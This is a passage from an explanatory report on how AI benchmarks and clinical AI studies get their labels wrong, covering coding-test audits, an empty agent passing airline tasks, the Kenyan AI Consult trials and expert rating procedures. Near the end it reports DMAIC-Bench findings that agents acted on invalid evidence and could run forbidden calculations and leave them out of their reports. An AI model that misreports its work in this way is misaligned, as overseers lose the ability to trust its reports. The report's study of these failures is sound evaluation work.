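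To see how faults affect scores, Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 of the faulty statements. Two models had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. In a separate test, repairing statements that were too weak lowered the scores. A benchmark can contain both kinds of fault, and their effects on the total score can partly cancel out.

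The same question arises when AI proves something new. In November 2025 Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, proved a Lean version of Erdős Problem 124. In the forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, started by Nguyễn (2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that someone first had to confirm that the statement was correct. The statement turned out to be weaker than the intended problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call this a mistake in formalisation, but the mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, says Erdős himself left out a key hypothesis. The proof is correct either way, and the disagreement is about which problem it solves.

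In *LeanReviewBench*, Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026) point to a manuscript in OpenAI's collection of AI-generated mathematics that requires a two-dimensional object. The Lean version omits that requirement, as OpenAI's documentation acknowledges. Qiu and colleagues also compared 197 formal statements from 18 Lean projects with their sources and judged 110 to be misaligned. They had searched the projects' histories for likely discrepancies, so this proportion is weak evidence of how common misalignment is.

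Someone still has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, but that is usually far less work than reading the proof. Qiu and colleagues mention a theorem about Brownian motion that depends on 227 definitions and results. A tool selects 14 of them for a person to review.

### Outcome validity and task validity

Zhu and colleagues sort faults like these under two conditions in their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of questions to ask about any test of AI agents:

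- **Outcome validity:** a passing verdict really means that the agent completed the task.
- **Task validity:** an agent can complete the task if, and only if, it has the ability that the task is supposed to measure.

The tests that import "get_annotation" by name lack outcome validity, because they fail patches that solve the problem. Task validity is easier to overlook. In some of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, leaving the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o.

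The database comparison was correct in those tasks, since the database ended up in the right state. But the empty agent passed without reading the policy or answering the customer, so a pass doesn't show whether an agent can apply airline rules. Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity. Running an empty agent takes almost no effort, and anyone who publishes a success rate could publish the empty agent's score beside it.

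### Two audits of coding tests

OpenAI had already tried to remove the bad tests from SWE-bench. In 2024, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026, the best scores had stalled at around 80%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault.

OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team verified any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details of one particular solution, and in 26 they checked for features that the task didn't mention. The other seven had various other faults.

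OpenAI's audit found faults in 82 of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems, but this 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing. Models will keep failing a test that rejects correct solutions, so such tests should be concentrated in that group. The number of faulty problems among the other 362 is unknown, but the 82 already found put the overall rate at 16.4% or more. Even this minimum is higher than Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10% for the whole benchmark, although the two organisations may have set different thresholds for a fault.

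The same selection makes the audit bad at finding tests that are too weak. Models tend to pass those, so an audit of failures will mostly find tests that are too strict. Weak tests are more likely to show up in an audit of passes. Zhang and colleagues cite a separate study that looked for weak tests and found 26 among the 500 problems.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, and then audited that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, describes the process. An automated filter read the instructions, tests and model attempts for every task and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks by two routes:

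| Route | Who decided | Broken tasks | Share of all 731 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent review | AI agents investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final judgment | 200 | 27.4% |
| Human review | Five software engineers reviewed each task | 249 | 34.1% |

These percentages cover the whole benchmark and assume that the 445 unflagged tasks are sound. Nobody reviewed those tasks in depth, so the true percentages could be higher. The engineers judged the flagged tasks before seeing the filter's analysis, but they knew that all of them had been flagged, which may have raised their count. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

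Models sometimes pass broken tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, but the engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so at least 105 of the passes were on tasks they considered broken. Weak tests explain some of these passes, and the engineers chose them as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Models may have passed others from memory. In the earlier audit, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that seemed almost impossible to solve from the description. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task never asked for, and the model's reasoning mentioned the software release that had introduced that parameter.

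Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) give a much broader estimate in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. Their AI auditor read 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported a major fault in 25.7% of the tasks. The faults included unclear instructions and broken environments as well as bad checks. The rate was lowest in maths (13.2%) and coding (14.1%) and highest in safety (42.2%).

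The auditor also makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues compared its findings with 21 faults that the maintainers of the Terminal-Bench 2 benchmark had fixed independently. It found 14 of them, and 58.3% of its findings matched the list. Some of the unmatched findings were probably real faults that the maintainers had missed. Still, the 25.7% is a rough guide at best, because the auditor's errors are this large in both directions.

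### Certifying a check

Audits like OpenAI's take a lot of expert time and come after people have already relied on the results. Zhang and colleagues describe a way to test a check in advance, by running it on attempts whose correct label is already known. They developed it for Veritas, a system that writes checks automatically, because they needed to know which benchmarks' official verdicts they could trust. The steps are:

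1. Collect a reference solution, an attempt that does nothing, some near misses (a correct solution with one step missing or one value slightly off) and some equivalents (correct solutions that differ from the reference).
2. Confirm that the check accepts the reference.
3. Confirm that it rejects the empty attempt and the near misses, and accepts the equivalents. A person reviews every surprising verdict, because the attempt may be at fault rather than the check.
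4. Delete one condition from the check at a time. Each time, at least one attempt should change its verdict. If none does, the attempts never tested that condition.
5. Run everything three times and confirm that no verdict changes.

Suppose a customer of the refund shop has bought a lamp for $45 and a rug for $30, and asks to return the lamp six days after delivery. The shop's original check tests only whether the database shows a refund. A stricter check tests whether it shows a $45 refund for the lamp.

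| Attempt | Correct label | Original check | Stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds $45 for the lamp | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Looks up the order twice, then refunds $45 for the lamp | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Does nothing | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Refunds $54 for the lamp | Failure | Acceptable | Failure |
| Refunds $30 for the rug | Failure | Acceptable | Failure |

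The original check wrongly accepts both near misses. The stricter check gets all five right, so the shop deletes its conditions one at a time. Deleting the amount condition lets the $54 refund pass, which shows that the condition works. Deleting the item condition changes nothing, because the $30 refund for the rug still fails on its amount. To test the item condition, the shop needs another near miss, a $45 refund recorded against the rug. It should also try an attempt that refunds the lamp correctly and then refunds the rug. The stricter check would accept that, so the shop has to add a condition that nothing else in the database has changed.

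Repeating the run could reveal a timing problem. If the program sometimes reads the database before the payment has gone through, the same transcript could fail on one run and pass on the next.

Transcript 57 is harder to check. A customer wants to return a coat after 40 days, and the correct response is to refuse, so the reference solution leaves the database unchanged. The original check rejects this solution because there is no refund. If the check instead required that there be no refund, it would accept the reference solution, but it would also accept an assistant that never replied. No check on the database can distinguish the two, because the database is the same in both cases. The shop could search the assistant's messages for a refusal, but that has all the problems of string matching. A refund on this order is certainly a failure, so the shop could instead use the check only to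 catch refunds, and send the transcript to the specialist if there is none.

Even a certified check covers only clauses (a) and (b) of the refund rule, which concern wrong refunds, because the order database does not record false statements or insults.

### Defects in official checks

Zhang and colleagues applied this method, or parts of it, to the official checks of several benchmarks. They tested 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench, and the check made no errors on 89. On another 33, it rejected the empty attempt but accepted at least one near miss, and caught only 53% of near misses on average. On the remaining 24, all airline tasks, the empty attempt passed the database comparison, and on 23 of these it received full marks. τ²-bench therefore still has the problem that Zhu and colleagues found in its predecessor, τ-bench.

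The table shows the defects they confirmed by running an attempt through the official check. It leaves out tasks whose reference solution did not run properly on their machines.

| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Confirmed defects |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 146 | 33 tasks accept a near miss, and 24 more accept the empty attempt on the database comparison |
| Agents' Last Exam (professional tasks) | 82 | 27 accept a wrong attempt or reject a correct one |
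| DeepSWE (coding) | 106 | 36 give full marks to the reference solution with a block of code removed |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 33 | 6 accept a defective output |
| TB-Science 0.1 (scientific computing) | 39 | 3 accept a defective output |
| MCP-Atlas (tool use, graded by a model judge) | 500 | 72 change their verdict on identical input, and 47 reject a correct paraphrase |

Some of these defects are large. One check in Agents' Last Exam compares five totals from a set of processed transactions but doesn't check which customer each transaction is assigned to. It gives full marks even when every transaction is assigned to "unknown customer".

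Other apparent test defects turned out not to be defects. On Terminal-Bench, Zhang and colleagues produced 133 altered versions of correct work by cutting commands or corrupting files, and 44 of them passed the official tests. They reviewed those 44 and found that 34 still met every requirement of the task, often because the change had removed nothing important, so those passes were correct.

They conclude that official checks are more often too lenient than too strict. That may be true, but most of the attempts they built were wrong, and wrong attempts can only expose leniency. For SWE-bench Verified, they tested each task with the original fix, an empty patch and the original fix with one line missing, and 138 of the 140 tasks they tried passed. None of these attempts is a correct solution that works differently from the original, so this method can't detect the main fault OpenAI's audit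 found. For example, tests that require a function called "get_annotation" would pass, because the original fix uses that name.

Zhang and colleagues accept that certification is necessary but not sufficient, since it covers only the attempts that someone thought to build. The refund shop should therefore build some unusual correct attempts. For example, an assistant might refund the lamp in two payments of $22.50, which a check for a single $45 payment would mark as a failure.

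Unusual correct attempts matter even more when a language model writes the check. On Terminal-Bench, the checks that Veritas wrote accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. In an airline example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote a check for a flight booking without access to the airline's policy. The check allowed the customer no free bags, but the policy allowed one, so the check rejected a correct booking.

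### What maintainers thought of code that passed

A check can work as its designers intended and still measure something narrower than its users assume. People often read a SWE-bench score as the share of real problems that a model can solve. METR tested that reading in March 2026 by asking the software's maintainers whether they would accept the models' patches.

Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches from five models, along with 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. METR didn't tell them where any particular patch came from. They decided whether they would merge each patch into the project's main code. If not, they gave a reason: it didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its code was poor.

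On average, the share of patches that maintainers would merge was 34.9 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests. But the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. This reduced the average gap to 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. The two gaps imply that about 58% of the patches passed the tests and about 23% would have been merged, or 33% after the adjustment.

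The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as they rejected the human ones. But they may have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects. In that case, the 68% is too high and the true gap is smaller than 24 points.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It had some evidence for this from a small, non-random sample. Maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 problems, and the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch for only one. OpenAI's audit found far more tests that reject valid patches, though in a sample chosen because o3 kept failing. If such tests are more common than METR's sample suggests, that would also make the gap smaller.

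METR cautions that the gap doesn't show that the models are incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had a single attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise the patch. Better instructions might also fix many of the quality problems. Because the maintainers lacked their usual automated checks, METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader. It also asked them not to object to a lack of new tests, which made the review more lenient.

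Whether a maintainer's rejection of a patch counts against the tests depends on the reason for it. The tests weren't designed to judge style, so they weren't wrong to pass a patch that a maintainer rejects for its style. But if the maintainer finds that the patch doesn't solve the problem, the tests probably missed a failure. METR found both kinds of rejection, in a mix that varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor but also had more patches that passed without solving the problem, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality.

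Whether tests or maintainers grade the work also affects forecasts of AI progress. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet on these problems, the horizon is about 50 minutes when tests grade the work and about 8 minutes when maintainers do. METR warns that both estimates are unstable because SWE-bench has too few long tasks, but it considers a large gap between them well supported.

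## Downstream outcomes as the standard

The maintainers in METR's study judged patches that nobody then used. Outcome labels instead record what happens when people use an output, which is usually what they care about most. That makes outcomes an appealing standard, but they are hard to record, and tracing a result back to one output is even harder.

### Building an outcome label

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. While they fill in a patient's record, a tool called AI Consult sends it to a language model and displays a green, yellow or red signal, with advice if the model flags a problem. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested the tool in a randomised trial of 9,691 patients, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*.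 They had to decide what would count as a failed treatment, much as the refund shop has to decide what counts as a disputed refund.

| Decision | Refund shop | Kenyan trial |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The customer disputes a charge on the order. | The patient returns with unresolved symptoms, needs unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffers a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. |
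| Window | 30 days from the conversation | 14 days from the visit |
| Source of the news | The card company sends a notice. | Research assistants phone on days 3 and 14. |
| Who confirms it | A clerk who cannot see which assistant handled the request | Two family physicians, working separately, who cannot see whether the clinician had the tool |
| Missing follow-up | Record "outcome unknown" and publish the count. | Keep phoning every day, then leave out the patients nobody reached. |
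| Attribution | The clerk decides whether the dispute is about this request. | The physicians decide whether the event relates to the original complaint. |

A longer window catches slower harm but also picks up more events unrelated to the output. The people who confirm events need to be blind to the group because confirming many of them takes judgement. A physician who likes the tool might be slower to call a prescription inappropriate if it came from a clinician who used it. The research assistants who phoned to ask about symptoms were also blind to the group, since the way they asked could affect the answers.

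Even a small percentage of missing follow-up can matter when failures are rare. Agweyu and colleagues lost contact with 61 patients in the group with the tool and 29 in the group without it, about 1% of the total. But they recorded only 102 failures in the first group and 94 in the second. If every lost patient had been a failure, the rates would have been 3.4% and 2.6% instead of 2.2% and 2.0%. That is very unlikely, but it shows why the number of missing patients should be small compared with the number of failures.

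An earlier study of the same tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), had far more missing responses. It relied on Penda's routine calls eight days after a visit, and about 61% of patients did not respond. Among those who did, 3.8% of the group with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the group without it. Chance could easily produce that difference, and the researchers treat it as exploratory because so many answers are missing.

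Attribution is the hardest item in the table to establish. An event can relate to the original complaint without being anyone's fault, as when pneumonia gets worse despite the right antibiotic. Showing that the care caused the event requires knowing how the same patient would have done with different care. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a paper on labels for decision-making algorithms, identifies this as a basic limit, because people see only the outcome of the decision that was made.

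### Good answers before bad results

One death reported by Korom and colleagues was that of an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the infant's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because red alerts were not reliably visible at that early stage. A label based only on the outcome would mark those alerts as failures, although the researchers think following them would probably have prevented or reduced the harm.

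Bad advice followed by a good result is probably more common in primary care. Many common illnesses clear up with little treatment, as trial co-author Alastair Denniston points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. A patient with a cold will usually be well in 14 days even if the clinician prescribes a useless antibiotic.

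An expert can separate the quality of a decision from luck only by judging it on what was known at the time. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, warn against letting later information into an evaluation. For example, a test of whether a model can identify sepsis should not include the antibiotics the patient later received. The refund shop's specialist should likewise label a transcript without knowing whether the customer later disputed the charge.

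### Outcomes that nobody could observe

A defendant can miss a court date only if a judge has released them. A researcher testing a program that predicts missed court dates therefore has outcomes only for released defendants, who presumably seemed safer to the judges. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that it arises in many settings where earlier decisions screen people in or out.

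Suppose the refund assistant only drafts replies, and a clerk decides whether to send them. Out of 200 drafts, the clerk sends 150 unchanged and rewrites 50. Customers dispute the charge after 6 of the 150, which is 4%. Nobody knows what would have happened if the clerk had sent the other 50 unchanged. If none of them would have led to a dispute, the dispute rate over all 200 drafts is 3%. If all of them would have, it is 28%. The clerk probably rewrote the worst drafts, so the true rate is probably above 4%, but nobody can tell from the records how far above.

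Statisticians can narrow this range with two assumptions, which *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses to get a single estimate:

- Among drafts that look the same in the records, the clerk's choice has nothing to do with whether the draft would have led to a dispute.
- Every kind of draft has some chance of being sent.

The first assumption fails if the clerk knows something that isn't in the records, such as how angry the customer sounded on the phone. The paper then gives only a range, and only for some ways of counting errors.

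D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that this problem is common in tests of AI because the data come from the same decision process that the AI is supposed to improve. Expert labels avoid it, because the policy specialist can read the 50 unsent drafts as easily as the others. The shop could also send a small random share of the drafts that the clerk wanted to rewrite and see what happens. That might be tolerable when an $80 coat is at stake, but it would be much harder to justify in decisions about bail or medical treatment.

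### Convenient proxies

The outcome that matters is often hard to measure, so people substitute one that is already in a database. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a program that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra help. The program predicted each patient's future health costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more to treat.

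That reasoning fails when people have unequal access to care. Health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients to whom the program gave the same score. Correcting the gap would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The program could have predicted costs perfectly and still ranked patients wrongly. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed an ordinary validity check as a reliable, well-measured quantity. Obermeyer and colleagues had to compare the program's scores with separate signs of illness to find the fault.

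A proxy for poor care can even be less common among patients who received worse care. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients whom physician reviewers thought had received inappropriate medicines sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. The researchers suggest that patients were responding to whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. A clinic that used outside visits as its failure label could therefore reward unnecessary prescriptions.

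The shop's disputed charges have both faults. Some customers don't know they can dispute a charge, so an assistant that treats them badly will look better than it should. Customers also rarely dispute a refund they shouldn't have received under the policy, like the one in transcript 57.

### Rare events

Serious failures are often rare, and rare events make it hard to tell two systems apart. Suppose a trial has two equal groups, with failure rates p₁ and p₂. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

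n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of patients needed, because the difference is squared in the denominator of the sample-size formula. The Kenyan trial also needed more patients because it assigned clinicians, not patients, to the two groups. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information. Agweyu and colleagues multiplied their sample size by 1.5 to allow for this.

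| Failure rate falls from 2% to | Patients needed in total | Multiplied by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,600 | 6,900 |
| 1.5% | 21,600 | 32,400 |
| 1.75% | 92,400 | 138,600 |

The trial was designed to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, with a target of 9,000 patients to allow for dropouts. Detecting the effect of a tool that prevented one failure in eight would have required a trial about 15 times as large.

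Deaths and hospital admissions are rarer still. In the group with the tool, 14 patients died or were admitted, compared with 17 in the group without it. Simulations after the first results suggested that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend the trial. Combining several events into one label, as the trial's main measure does, gives more events to count, but a return visit for a lingering cough then counts as much as a death.

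The shop has the same difficulty, though with far less at stake. If customers dispute 7% of one assistant's conversations and 6% of another's, the shop would need about 19,000 conversations to detect the difference reliably.

### What randomisation solves

In a randomised trial, researchers assign the tool to clinicians at random. With enough clinicians, the two groups should have similar skills and similar patients, even in ways nobody recorded. A difference in failure rates that is too large to be luck must come from the tool or from something that happened after the assignment, such as uneven follow-up. Researchers don't have to work out what caused each failure. The trial also avoids selective labels when the question is whether access to the tool helps, because researchers follow the patients in both groups.

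The trial doesn't show which pieces of advice helped. A panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from it and found that clinicians had fully followed 195, partly followed 573 and not followed 232. Comparing the patients in those three groups would reintroduce the problem of selective labels, since clinicians may have followed the advice for their sickest patients.

Chance can also leave the groups uneven, especially with only 103 clinicians. The trial analysed 585 patients without the tool and 90 with it at one clinic, and 401 without it and 1,088 with it at another. This imbalance probably explains why the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool (2.2% against 2.0%), but the odds of failure were 23% lower with it after the researchers adjusted for the clinic and the clinician. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. That interval includes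 1, which would mean no difference, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

The groups can also influence each other. Clinicians with and without the tool worked in the same buildings and could discuss patients. A configuration error also briefly gave some of the comparison group access to the tool. Both problems would make the tool look less effective than it is. Randomisation also does not fix a poor proxy or recover missing outcomes.

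### Two Kenyan studies of AI Consult

The 2025 study and the 2026 trial appear to disagree about the same tool.

| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 30 January to 18 April 2025 | 22 April to 16 July 2025 |
| Size | 39,849 visits, of which physicians reviewed 5,666 | 9,691 patients |
| Main label | A physician who reads the record finds a clinically meaningful error | Treatment failure within 14 days |
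| Result | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool | 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without |

Both studies were randomised, so randomisation does not explain the difference between their results. Although Korom and colleagues call their work a quality improvement study, Penda randomly assigned half of the clinicians in each clinic to the tool. The trial by Agweyu and colleagues also reproduced the earlier finding of an improvement when physicians reviewed records, even though it found no clear change in outcomes. Physicians reviewed 2,000 records, and the odds of an appropriate diagnosis and of an appropriate treatment plan were each about 1.7 times as high with the tool.

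Low power alone could explain this. The 2025 results imply that reviewers found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Only about 2% of the trial's patients had a treatment failure, so most errors of the kind reviewers mark probably don't lead to a recorded failure within two weeks. If the tool reduced failures by 13%, as it did treatment errors, the rate would fall from 2% to about 1.74%, and a trial would need around 128,000 patients to detect the difference. The confidence interval easily includes a 13% reduction, though not the halving that the researchers designed the trial to detect.

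The 14-day window may also have been too short, as Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge. Treatment for high blood pressure, for example, mostly brings its benefits over years. But clinicians with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults assessed, against 5.5% for clinicians without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They were also no more likely to start treatment. A longer follow-up might have found other benefits, but these figures give little reason to expect one for blood pressure.

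Differences between versions of the tool are a weaker explanation, because both studies used GPT-4o and Agweyu and colleagues call the two tools "almost identical". The way clinics used the tool differed more. In the 2025 study, Penda coached clinicians and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues in resolving red alerts. Before this began, the reduction in treatment errors was 4.3%, which could have been chance. Afterwards it was 12.7%. The trial added no incentives to use the tool.

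The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended, in largely the same clinics, so some clinicians in its comparison group had probably used AI Consult already. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with the tool became less likely to trigger a red alert in the first place, which suggests that they were learning from it. If they kept what they learned, the comparison group would have had fewer failures too.

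The most troubling explanation is that reviewers rewarded better records instead of better care. Reviewers see only what the clinician wrote down, and the tool prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the 2025 study, the typical note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without. If a clinician asks about allergies but doesn't record the answer, a reviewer may count an error. A reminder to record it would remove that error from the count without changing the patient's treatment.

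Korom and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 review the records. It found 21.5% fewer treatment errors with the tool, while the physicians found 12.7% fewer. They suggest the effect may be larger with GPT-4.1 because clinicians using the tool are already writing for a language model. The physicians often disagreed with each other about whether a visit contained a treatment error (kappa 0.22). Random disagreement would tend to hide a real improvement, but a shared preference for fuller notes could make the tool appear to reduce errors when it didn't.

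Low statistical power is enough to explain why the two studies' results differ, and the evidence is consistent with either a small benefit or none. But reviewers may be judging the paperwork, which should be tested directly. A study in Nigeria comes close to doing this.

### The same patients judged in three ways

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied health workers at two clinics in Kano. For each patient, a health worker wrote a care plan, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic then examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment. Later, the physician compared the health worker's two plans without being told which one came after the feedback.

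The health workers said the feedback helped them provide better care for 95% of patients, and they changed their prescriptions for 54%. The table shows how often each group of physicians found any error in the plans.

| Who judged the plans | Patients | Plans with an error before feedback | Change after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site physicians | 450 | 64.2% | 0.9 points lower (could be chance) |
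| Academic physicians, from the written notes | 59 | 63.4% | 15.8 points lower |
| On-site physicians, for the same 59 patients | 59 | 93.2% | 3.6 points lower (could be chance) |

The researchers chose the 59 patients because the on-site physicians had rated the first plan as very harmful, or had rated the two plans very differently. This helps explain the 93.2% and means that the results for these patients don't apply to the rest. But comparing the two groups of physicians is still informative, because they judged the same plans. Their agreement on whether a plan risked short-term harm was barely better than chance (kappas of 0.06 and 0.03), and it was higher for long-term harm (kappas of about 0.3).

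On-site physicians saw small changes across the larger group. The feedback reduced the share of plans with a missing medicine by 2.5 percentage points, from 38.3%. It also increased the number of tests the physicians considered unlikely to be useful, from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

Laboratory tests provided a third standard. Research staff offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, even if the physician hadn't ordered them. This largely avoided the selective labels problem because the researchers could count cases that everyone had missed, although some patients declined the tests. The feedback led health workers to order fewer malaria tests for patients who turned out not to have malaria, but more unnecessary tests for the other two conditions. One of the 27 anaemia tests it added was positive. Neither the share of missed cases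 nor the share of patients who would have received the wrong treatment changed significantly for any of the three conditions.

The laboratory results also show the limits of using the on-site physicians as the standard. Of 49 patients with abnormal results for anaemia, the physicians had ordered a test for only four, and the health workers' first plans had also included a test for four.

A manual review suggested that the disagreement between the two groups of physicians came mainly from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The feedback changed these patients' care, and the academic physicians rated the changes more favourably than the on-site physicians did. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the academic physicians, who had more training, may have understood the long-term risk better, or that the on-site physicians, who had met the patients, may have doubted that more aggressive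 treatment would work.

The two groups may also have disagreed for a simpler reason. The language model's instructions described high blood pressure as a low priority for these clinics unless there were signs of a severe heart condition. If the on-site physicians shared that view, the two groups were partly disagreeing about what should count as a failure. A blood test can't settle that question, but a written rule could have settled it before anyone read the plans.

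The blinding was imperfect. The on-site physicians correctly guessed which plan had followed the feedback 58% of the time, and they tended to favour the plan they believed was assisted. Adjusting for their guesses barely changed the results. The more serious limitation is that nobody carried out the health workers' plans. The study therefore shows that reviewers reading notes can reach a different verdict from physicians who met the patients, but without patient outcomes it can't show which verdict was right.

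### Care with AI help and AI outputs

The main results of all three studies apply to care that a person gave or planned with AI help, so none of them is a failure rate for the AI model itself.

One malaria case in the Nigerian study shows how much that person can affect the outcome. The model advised the health worker to confirm a positive test before starting treatment. The health worker instead removed the test from the plan and kept the medicine. The patient did have malaria, so the revised plan counted as a missed case, although the model's advice had been sound. A clinician can also ignore bad advice, with the result that the patient recovers.

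The studies do contain some labels for the model's outputs. Agweyu and colleagues' panel judged 42 of the 1,000 red alerts (4.2%) to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. That figure leaves out visits in which the model should have raised a red alert and didn't. Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to compare each suggested change with the on-site physician's plan. GPT-5 classed 53% of the suggestions as bringing the health worker's plan closer to the physician's and 35% as moving it further away. Health workers followed only about a third of the suggestions.

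Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend matching each measure to the claim it supports, be it about output quality, clinical usefulness or patient outcomes. A clinic deciding whether to buy AI Consult needs to know how patients do when its own clinicians use it. A developer who wants to know how often the model gives bad advice needs qualified people to read its advice, including what clinicians ignored.

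## Collecting independent expert judgements

With only one expert, nobody can tell how much the labels depend on who assigned them, so the refund shop hires a second policy specialist. The second set of labels is useful only if the specialists work independently, which means they share the transcript, the order record and the written rule but nothing else that could influence their judgement. Otherwise they can agree because they made the same mistake, like the two specialists with last year's policy.

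### A procedure for the refund shop

| Step | Error it prevents | How its absence shows in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Choose people who decide such cases at work, and test them on transcripts with settled labels. | The rater doesn't know the policy. | One rater keeps getting the same kind of case wrong, such as faulty goods. |
| Have at least two people label each transcript. | One person's slip or habit becomes the reference label. | Nobody can calculate agreement, and failure rates differ between raters who received random shares of the work. |
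| Train raters on pilot transcripts and leave those labels out of the results. | Raters are still learning the rule when they start. | Raters change many of their early labels when they see the same transcripts again. |
| Shuffle the order separately for each rater. | Tiredness or growing strictness looks like a difference between assistants. | The failure rate rises or falls with position in the queue. |
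| Hide which assistant wrote the replies. | Raters favour a product they like. | Raters guess the source more often than chance allows. |
| Hide all other labels. | Raters copy each other or a program. | Agreement drops on a batch that the same people label blind. |
| Fix what evidence raters may consult. | Two raters answer different questions. | Disagreements cluster on facts that only one of them looked up. |
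| Mix in transcripts with settled labels. | Raters stop paying attention. | Some labels arrive faster than anyone could read. |

Who counts as an expert depends on the label. A contract lawyer knows more law than the shop's specialist but doesn't know whether the shop treats a coat with a missing button as faulty. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of AI models on work from 44 occupations, such as an accountant's spreadsheet or a nurse's report. The experts needed at least four years in the occupation and had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. In medicine, an occupation can be too broad a category for choosing experts. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) matched each question to a physician in the relevant specialty.

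Two raters are enough to reveal a disagreement, and a third helps to show whether one of them often disagrees with the other two. GDPval used three for each output. Experts took 109 minutes on average to grade a task for the first time, which cost about $86 at typical wages. An evaluator who can't afford several raters for every item can have a second rater grade a random sample.

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents stop an industrial analysis when a check shows that the data are unfit for it. In a pilot, certified quality-improvement experts judged 30 decision points, and the researchers used the results to revise their scoring. For the measurement itself, the experts judged 60 new points under a fixed protocol. They found that, in their reports, the agents acted on invalid evidence at an estimated 47% of the points where they should have changed course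 or stopped (95% interval 31% to 61%). A program separately checked which calculations the agents had run, because an agent can run a forbidden calculation and then leave it out of its report.

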